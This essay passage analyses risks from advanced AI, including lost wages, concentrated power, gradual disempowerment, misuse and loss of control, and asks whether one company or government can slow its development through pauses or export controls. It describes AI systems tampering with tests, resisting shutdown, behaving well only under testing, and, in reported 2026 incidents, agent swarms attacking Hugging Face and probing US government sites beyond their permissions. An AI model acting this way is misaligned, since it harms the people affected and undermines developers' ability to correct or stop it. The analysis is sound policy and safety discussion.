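Barnett and colleagues cite the decline of child labour as a precedent. Farming families once needed their children to work, but machines made families richer, and societies sent the children to school. Governments in developed countries have also spent a growing share of national income on welfare, from under 10% in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. Barnett and colleagues expect this to continue. They calculate that if output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the United States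 could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

They compare humanity's future position with that of Qatar's citizens, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce. Migrants do most of the work, while citizens can retire at 50 with pensions of at least $5,700 a month. This is good evidence that a state can support people whose work it hardly needs. But citizens receive this money because the law entitles them to it, and most migrants have no such right. The comparison doesn't show who would be in the citizens' position after full automation.

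The child-labour precedent has a similar weakness. Children who stopped working had parents who earned wages, could vote and wanted to look after them. Adults who lose their jobs to AI would have to rely on their own savings and political influence.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people with almost no capital might starve, but think the risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies. Most of the world's people live elsewhere. A country that exports clothing or runs call centres could lose those wages without gaining any right to tax the foreign companies that own the AI. Some countries would probably share the gains and others wouldn't, so laws and ownership would affect poverty much more than they would affect the fall in wages.

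### Concentration of power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Officials can also leak plans, and workers can strike. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a small group could rule without the cooperation of so many people.

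Cheap machine intelligence creates this danger because it can replace people who might refuse illegal orders. Engineers could design AI systems to refuse such orders, and legislators could require it. Whether they would is uncertain, because the people who commission the systems may prefer obedience.

AI could also concentrate wealth. If machines do most of the work, most income goes to the people who own them. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and the technology is only partly the reason. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) traces today's American AI industry back to Cold War military research, later government spending and tax relief, and investors who had made money in the dot-com boom. Different policies might have spread ownership more widely, and governments could still do so.

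Removing competition makes this problem worse. In the thought experiment with only one developer, that developer has the kind of power people fear. Katzke and Futerman raised the same worry about a national superintelligence project. Several roughly equal rivals would limit one another, although each might still dominate its own employees or citizens.

### Gradual loss of influence

People might lose control of society even if nobody seizes power and no AI system rebels. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on human work and thought. A government that ruins its people loses taxpayers and soldiers, and a company that nobody will work for has to close.

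If AI does the work, people lose some of both kinds of influence. In the earlier example, people's wages fall from 60% of output to about 6% once nine in ten workers are AI systems. With less to spend, people have less say in what companies produce. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need for educated or contented citizens, as is already the case in some oil states. AI systems could also produce most of the stories and arguments people encounter, and get better at exploiting people's weaknesses.

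These losses could make one another worse. People with less money usually have less political influence, and a government that ignores them is less likely to restore their income. Kulveit and colleagues think people could irreversibly lose influence this way, even if each step seemed reasonable at the time.

This is a serious objection to *Life after work*, in which Mechanize's founders expect governments to tax automated production and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people without economic power would then depend on the state to protect them just when the state needed them less. Mechanize's founders argue that the rich can't have much political power, since they have failed to abolish progressive taxation. But that failure, like a century of growing welfare budgets, comes from a period when governments needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

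Competition explains much of the pressure to hand decisions to AI. A bank that checks every loan by hand will struggle against one whose AI approves loans in seconds, even if both would rather keep human judgement. Without rivals, people could choose the slower method, although some would delegate anyway for convenience. People lose bargaining power when institutions no longer need their labour, whoever builds the AI, but laws still determine who can vote, who owns what, and which decisions a person must make.

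Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment are too deterministic. They include feedback that worsens the decline but not feedback that slows it, and they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with little opposition. He argues that people act on what they believe is coming, as in a bank run, when customers' fears bring down a sound bank. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may organise against it long before it does. Such expectations could cause a sudden break in social life, which he calls a "social singularity".

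He is right that workers and voters would probably resist, which is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But people have the most power to resist while employers and governments still need them. A general strike would achieve little if machines could do all of the strikers' jobs. His objection is more convincing about the early stages than the later ones, and it doesn't guarantee that people will win the conflicts he expects.

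### Misuse by small groups

If Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is right, one of the capabilities people eventually obtain might be too destructive for civilisation to survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

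Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Secrecy would eventually have failed, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom considers it luck that the material for a real bomb is so hard to make.

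Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

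The danger from weapons of mass destruction depends on how many people are able to use them. If one person in a million would use such a weapon given the chance, there is about a 0.1% chance that a group of 1,000 people with that ability includes an attacker, while a group of 10 million would include about ten. A destructive enough weapon would be dangerous even if it were hard to make. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if five semi-skilled people could, with a year's work, make a pathogen that kills billions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

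Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks being confident that it is false would be unreasonable. Advanced AI could make the hypothesis more likely to be true by giving a small group expert help that it couldn't otherwise find. The group would still need materials and equipment, and would have to carry out the practical work.

Some people want to kill on a large scale no matter who builds AI, and easier access to expertise would help some of them. How much it helps depends heavily on design and law. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and can keep the parameters private. Governments can control the materials an attacker would need. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines. Competition can weaken these protections if it leads developers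 to release models before testing them properly.

Bostrom thinks the world would need much more effective global governance and real-time surveillance everywhere to protect against black balls in general. These measures could prevent an attack, but they would also give whoever ran them enormous power.

He also describes a vulnerability that doesn't require anyone to be malicious. In a much worse version of global warming, millions of people would each have an ordinary reason to do something slightly harmful, and together they would devastate civilisation. Gradual disempowerment, if it happens, would be similar. A company that replaces one manager with AI does almost no harm, but the effect may be very different if every company does so.

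### Loss of control

An AI system is out of control when it acts against its developers' wishes and they can't correct or stop it. This could happen because developers train modern AI systems by rewarding good results rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and a system may learn unwanted behaviour that earned rewards in training. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests might learn to tamper with them. Being switched off or running out of resources would hinder almost any goal, so a capable system might act to prevent both. It might also behave well only when it detected that someone was testing it.

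The problem could get harder if AI systems build their more capable successors with little or no human work, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. People would then understand less of the process, and a fault in one system could carry over to the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control.

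Bostrom's nuclear examples suggest that a careful developer with no rivals would still face this risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute to the explosion. This was an ordinary scientific mistake, and the same kind of mistake in the earlier calculation could have ended life on Earth.

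Bostrom distinguishes such accidents from cases where people know about a risk but go ahead because they fear a rival. He thinks that if the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had needed ten years to be sure either way, they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Any very powerful and poorly understood AI probably has some chance of containing a hidden error, whoever builds it. Racing raises the risk because developers have less time to look for errors.

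The danger also depends on design. A system that can write software, spend money and run for weeks without supervision has many more ways to escape anyone's control than one that can only predict the shape of proteins. Developers choose how much freedom to give a system, but customers will often want it to have more.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of disaster from AI depends largely on people's choices and is not fixed, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says much the same about misuse, and expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI.

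The first part of this is well supported, since both dangers clearly depend on what developers do. TheChance that the dangers can become very small is more of a hope, and Amodei's company depends on it. He also describes a world where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and all of them would have to choose well. As with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome may depend on the least careful developer.

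### How much time people have to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have decades to adjust. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products happen at different speeds. Someone may invent a method long before hospitals, courts and factories have reorganised to use it. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay in replacing it is very costly.

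A later guide to "AI as Normal Technology" explains that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable. It compares AI to electricity and predicts profound effects. Its main claim is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to influence the result. According to the guide, better AI is unlikely to remove the obstacles to adoption, because many of them lie outside the technology.

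Obstacles to using AI can disappear quickly. Nearly a year after AI companies released models that reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Then OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the appropriate model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Laws and hospitals take longer to change than a chatbot's settings, but AI may itself help companies reorganise. The evidence from Denmark fits slow adoption, while the gap among young workers suggests that some groups may feel the effects much earlier than others.

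Slow adoption would help most with wages and the gradual loss of influence, because both depend on large numbers of organisations changing how they work. It offers much less protection against misuse, since a criminal group doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they rely on slow adoption in their case on jobs but on resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society, in their case on misuse.

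Loss of control is the hardest problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Developers run AI systems during training and testing and use them in their own research, so a system could do damage before any customer has it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so isn't especially hard. If they are wrong, slow adoption by hospitals and courts won't help much.

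The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper also expects a long period of adjustment, but he thinks it will never end. He objects to the common idea that humanity will make AI safe, or fail to, at one decisive moment. He points out that nuclear engineers have largely solved how to make reactors and bombs do what their operators want, but nuclear war still threatens the world. Even perfectly obedient AI could have malicious or reckless owners, and whole economies could still change in ways nobody intended. He therefore wants less emphasis on the technical problem of making AI follow its developers' intentions, and more on government expertise, transparency and preparation for disasters.

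Critics reply that AI much more capable than people would either solve many of today's institutional problems or leave humans with no control, so the struggle might last a few decades instead of forever. They also say that technical work is still needed, just as better containment for dangerous viruses is worth inventing even though some laboratories handle them without proper containment. Casper's nuclear comparison is convincing about misuse and power, which no engineer can settle permanently, but less convincing about loss of control, because a bomb can't resist its owners' attempts to correct it.

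### What has to be faced and what is still open

The table applies the test to the main parts of each problem, on the assumption that AI can replace most human work and that people use it widely.

| Problem | Comes with cheap machine intelligence | Effect of competition | Open to design and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | Less need for human labour | Faster replacement | Who owns AI and who receives its income |
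| Concentrated power | Rulers need fewer people's cooperation | Can limit any one group's power | Ownership, and whether AI refuses illegal orders |
| Gradual loss of influence | Institutions depend less on people | Pressure to hand over decisions | Voting rights, and decisions reserved for people |
| Misuse | Cheaper expertise for attackers and defenders | Hasty releases | Safeguards, access and control of materials |
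| Loss of control | Some risk of hidden errors | Fewer precautions | AI's freedom to act, testing and oversight |

Every society that uses advanced AI would have to find a way for people to live and keep their political influence when others no longer need their work. It would also have to deal with people who want to cause harm getting expertise more cheaply. Mass poverty, dictatorship and a machine takeover don't follow from cheap machine intelligence alone. That doesn't make them unlikely, because competition and bad laws could lead to them, and both are common.

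Measures against one problem can make another worse. If a few developers keep advanced AI under tight control, terrorists will find it harder to get, but those developers may become too powerful. If everyone can download it, power will probably be more widely spread, but so will the means of attack. Governments can choose a policy between these extremes, and they can reduce both dangers somewhat, but they are unlikely to eliminate both. Voters who want part ownership of AI, or a legal right to income from it, have a reason to ask while companies and governments still need their work.

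## How much can one company, movement or government change alone?

Even if advanced AI is coming and will bring hard problems, one group might still affect when it arrives and what it is like. A capable group can start, hasten or shape a technology alone, but it can stop one only if every other group that could build it stops too. A company could therefore do a lot to bring about advanced AI but have almost no power to prevent it.

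Delaying advanced AI is easier than stopping it, but in a simple model, the leading developer can cause a delay no longer than its lead. Suppose the leader delays its next AI system by *d* months, and the second developer is *g* months behind. If nobody else changes their plans, the second developer reaches the leader's position after *g* months and carries on from there. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has, slips by at most the smaller of *d* and *g*. If *g* is three months, a six-week delay can set the frontier back six weeks, but a one-year delay can set it back only three months. A developer in second place can't slow the frontier by pausing, and a leader that has used up its lead can't slow it again until it regains the lead.

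Anthropic came close to testing this in the summer of 2022, when it finished training the first version of Claude and Amodei decided not to release it because he feared setting off a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, a similar product, and the race began anyway. Anthropic held Claude back for at least six months, until March 2023, but the public got a chatbot of that kind after about three. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected it was right, but that it wasn't "totally clear-cut".

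### When rivals react

In the model, rivals don't react to what the leader does, but in practice they usually do. A rival that has been copying the leader will slow down when there is nothing new to copy. A rival might also accept the leader's reasons and delay its own work, or it might win over the leader's customers, investors and staff and speed up. The table shows how long the frontier would stand still in each case if the second developer started three months behind.

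| What the second developer does | Leader delays six weeks | Leader delays one year |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| Works at half speed | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| Delays by six months too | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| Works 50% faster | 6 weeks | 2 months |

A short pause by the leading developer has the same immediate effect whatever its rival does, but the later effects can differ a lot. If the pause leads the second developer to work 50% faster and it keeps up that pace, it makes up all the lost progress within six months of the start of the pause. After that, AI is more advanced than it would have been without the pause. That is a large speedup for one pause to cause, but the possibility explains why someone who wants slower progress might still worry about pausing alone.

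### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

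OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. Its *Path to Astra* dates the restart to 28 August. Six days later the company released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president suggested that people might come to see it as the arrival of human-level general AI, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). The pauses may have delayed the frontier by a few weeks, but hardly more.

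Anthropic had also found its agents taking unauthorised actions, and it paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers.

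He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He doesn't want developers to stop training models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also defines pacing as "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time under market pressure.

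Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Now he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. No company could gain that much time alone. He says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the simple model gives one company a few months and the United States as a whole a year at best, which is why he needs the second and third steps.

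OpenAI paused again in late September, after finding that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

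On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing, announcing that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's parameters better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

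Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, although it may use it for safety research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company made a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its capabilities researchers on an older model for about 15% of the time, a 60-day wait for two-thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait for almost all of it.

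Other companies didn't wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and says that the last of them ranks first on one index of coding agents. Under the simple model, Anthropic's delay didn't slow the frontier at all if Google is right and was also ahead in general, but delayed it by the full six weeks if Anthropic was ahead by at least that much. Different tests put different companies first, so the effect could be anything from zero to six weeks.

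Anthropic kept selling new models too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* lists a release ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more on 9 November, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check when pretraining starts. This is fair, but Tech Trenches also gives the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had told investors in October that it had postponed a new model by more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

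The delay is small compared with the acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that loses six weeks of work in a year still makes nearly 1.8 times as much progress as it would have in a full year at the earlier pace.

### A pledge to pause, and who gains from slowing down

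Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to hold back models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model at one risk level without fully defining the next level first, which the original policy had required it to do. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated.

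In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old promise, it now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments, though the company says missing them would reflect poorly on it.

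The delay model gives Anthropic some support, because a company with no lead can't slow the frontier by pausing. But a company that is about to train a model it can't control has another reason to pause, since stopping removes one possible source of disaster even if a rival takes the lead the next day. The new condition also lets Anthropic judge the size of its own lead, and excuses it from pausing when the race is closest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, teams that can see one another's progress take the most risk when the race is close.

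Still, nine months after it weakened the pledge, the company postponed a model, so it can slow down without having promised to. Nothing in 2026 tested whether it would do so for a year if the delay threatened the business.

Critics also say that calls to slow down serve the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argues that only incumbents can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and keep everyone else out. He also criticizes Amodei for discussing AI alignment at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch AI off.

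Amodei's proposed rules cover only companies with models at or near the frontier, so most startups would be exempt. But a startup that wanted to compete at the frontier would have to comply, and the costs of audits and tests would be harder for it to bear than for Anthropic. The charge therefore has some merit as an objection to the law Amodei wants. It explains much less about the delay, since postponing its own model doesn't protect a company from competitors that carry on.

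Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay.

### Changing what rivals do

Amodei's main answer to the limits of acting alone is that a company can influence its rivals by example, which he calls the "race to the top". He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

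There is decent evidence of such copying. After Anthropic published its safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. These policies can affect what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical abilities to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow down. OpenAI might well have written such a framework without Anthropic's example, and it might have slowed Astra without a framework. But this is about as close as the record comes to one company's safety practice later delaying a rival's model.

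Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field by staying in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers this a bad bargain. He thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, and that its example draws others into a race to superintelligence in exchange for practices that won't make it safe. He adds that the evaluators haven't had an employee's full access, since even well-meaning companies have secrets to protect.

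Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that every country joined, which Amodei leaves open. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states could build AI first, because AI has benefits, and because he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country paused together. Someone who rejects a pause because rivals won't join should therefore welcome a joint one, but the other two reasons would still count against it.

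OpenAI, a competitor of Amodei's company, complains of the same problem. In a post published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that their September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that they make such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. One company can therefore make a practice respectable by example, but it can't make others accept the same competitive disadvantage.

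### The safety movement's mixed record

The AI safety movement is a loose group of researchers, donors and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its members have warned about AI for years, and some have also done a great deal to build it.

Two of the leading AI developers exist partly because people were worried about AI. Fear of uncontrolled AI motivated the creation of OpenAI in 2015. Its founders thought a nonprofit would be a more trustworthy builder than Google, which then had the leading laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Amodei led the work at OpenAI on GPT-3, the model that ChatGPT was developed from, and then left to co-found Anthropic. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model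 of its day.

A new developer near the front also makes everyone else's restraint less effective. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and safety-minded founders start a company that gets to within three months of it. The leader acting alone can now cause a delay of three months instead of six. To make up for this, the new company has to be willing to slow down when the leader does, or to improve other companies' behaviour enough to outweigh the lost time.

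The movement has fewer clear successes at slowing AI. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, and no major developer did. That November OpenAI's board, which included people from the movement, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In a 2023 report listed by gwern, McMillan and Seetharaman interpreted his firing as a sign of the influence of people who want AI to slow down, and his return as a sign of its limits. The board said only that Altman hadn't been consistently candid with it. Either way, the board had the legal authority to change the company's leadership but couldn't make its decision last, because the staff could take their skills elsewhere.

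The movement has probably done more to shape AI than to slow it. Its members wrote the early safety policies and trained many of the people who now test models. They may also deserve some credit for the pauses of 2026, though those mostly followed accidents that might have frightened any company. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says the movement's concerns reached a wide public that summer, when the Hugging Face attack coincided with anger about data centres. She says she hadn't been sure this would happen.

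We can't calculate the movement's net effect. Google had systems similar to ChatGPT that it hadn't released. Without OpenAI, it might have released one within a few months or held them back for years. We also don't know what companies founded without any concern for safety would have done in 2026. The movement clearly seems to have helped start two frontier developers, but it is much less clear that it has delayed any model by more than a few months. Its influence on how developers test and train their models could matter more than either effect if it prevents a disaster.

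### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter that warned Roosevelt about the bomb, had spent the previous months trying to keep the science behind the bomb secret. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann obtained results in Berlin that physicists soon explained as fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilard realised that if each split released further neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might have to keep such results out of print.

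In March, Szilard's group and Enrico Fermi's group, both at Columbia University in New York, detected the extra neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back publication. Szilard's friends wrote and cabled colleagues in Europe to ask them to do the same, and the British were willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie's team, which had already reported extra neutrons in the journal *Nature*, refused. They replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had told the press about related work. The Columbia groups gave up and published in April. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released 3.5 neutrons.

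German scientists read the French paper and alerted their government within days. On 24 April two of them wrote to the army about nuclear explosives, and on 29 April the education ministry held a meeting on uranium. In the delay model's terms, Szilard was willing to wait as long as necessary, but the rival laboratory was already as far along as he was. His plan needed everyone's consent, so one team was enough to defeat it.

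Szilard's second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Fermi found that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly did. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, held back a paper suggesting that the common form of uranium could be turned into a new element fit for chain reactions. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee, and American journals sent it papers on fission before deciding whether to print them. The arrangement was voluntary, but those involved kept to it.

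The secrecy may have hindered Germany. In 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite there and got a much worse result than Fermi, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on scarce heavy water from Norway, where the Allies sabotaged production. If Bothe had seen Fermi's figure, he might have doubted his own. But at least one German colleague recognised the problem of impurities, and the army may have rejected purer graphite because it cost too much, so historians can't say how much time the secrecy gained. Secrecy could also reveal the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

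The two attempts differed mainly in who had to agree. By the summer of 1940 Germany had defeated France, and most of the physicists with results worth hiding were in the United States and Britain, where they had a common enemy and a committee to organise them. Szilard got almost nowhere while he depended on persuading scattered individuals. His letter to Roosevelt urging the government to act probably had a larger effect than his appeals to colleagues to hold back their results.

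### One government and the supply of chips

Unlike Szilard, a government can bind every developer in its territory by law. If the United States slowed all its developers at once, the gap that mattered would be between the best American developer and the best Chinese one. The government can also try to widen that gap. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times.

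ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gathers the best current estimates of America's lead over China in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimates that this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, a longer lead than Epoch AI found.

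The institute attributes the difference, about six and a half months, to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. ChinaTalk describes one campaign in which Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Anthropic's models. Chinese companies also benefit from being slightly behind because they can, for example, buy training data more cheaply a few months later or read about methods that already work. American developers have begun to hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards.

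These estimates are rough, and they don't isolate the effect of export controls. Chinese developers have less money than American ones, so they would have less computing power even without the controls. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Smugglers also bring some restricted chips into China. The controls have probably contributed to the gap in computing power, and that gap has probably kept China further behind than it would otherwise be, but it is hard to say more than that with confidence. The controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from building very capable models.

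Export controls also don't slow the frontier, since they hold back developers who are behind it. But they can give the leading country more time to slow down without losing its lead. ChinaTalk argues that the United States has more of this time than most people think. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it provides a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. American developers could then give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead from chips.

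Delaying the release of models may shrink the American lead even less. If American developers waited an extra six months to release each new model, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to copy it, so the gap between them might barely change. But a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so this kind of delay protects the public from misuse without necessarily slowing progress or preventing an accident inside the company.

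If all American developers stopped, Chinese developers might catch up after about seven months, since they could still learn from the American models already on sale. ChinaTalk puts the gap at 13 to 14 months if China couldn't learn from American work at all, a more optimistic estimate of how long the frontier would stand still. Either delay is longer than one company could achieve, but only the longer one would give the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. The United States could extend the delay further only if China slowed down as well.

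The US government has the most power to slow AI but doesn't currently want to use it. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop its progress because it was so far ahead of China. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the US lead, and supports tighter export controls partly because they would let American developers take more care. The controls make it possible to slow down or not, and that choice is political.

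Governments have so far done more to shape AI than to slow it. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about their safety procedures and tests. A single state's law can have influence well beyond its borders, because anyone can read the test results that a developer publishes to comply with it. A state ban on training frontier models would have much less influence, because developers could train them elsewhere.

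## Can rivals agree to slow down together?

If every developer slows down, nobody is left to catch up, so rivals acting together could delay advanced AI much longer than any of them could alone. The difficulty is getting them to trust each other. John Strand, who owns a security company, argues in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

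Rivals who would both hold back if they trusted each other are playing an assurance game, which game theorists often explain with a hunting story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters surrounding a deer stay in place, they will catch it and eat well. If any hunter leaves to chase a hare, which is a smaller but surer meal, the deer escapes. A hunter therefore has a reason to leave only if he doubts that the others will stay.

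Two governments that both fear a catastrophe may therefore race anyway, each because it expects the other to. They also can't be sure that they want the same thing. A government that thinks advanced AI is fairly safe would be glad to race alone, and has every reason to hide this. A lasting agreement needs four things:

1. A shared view of the danger, so that both sides prefer holding back together to winning.
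2. A defined limit, so that both know what counts as cheating.
3. A way to detect cheating early enough to do something about it.
4. A response that leaves a cheat no better off.

### How inspection changes the choice

A small example shows how much detection matters. Suppose that you run a cautious government and value the possible outcomes like this:

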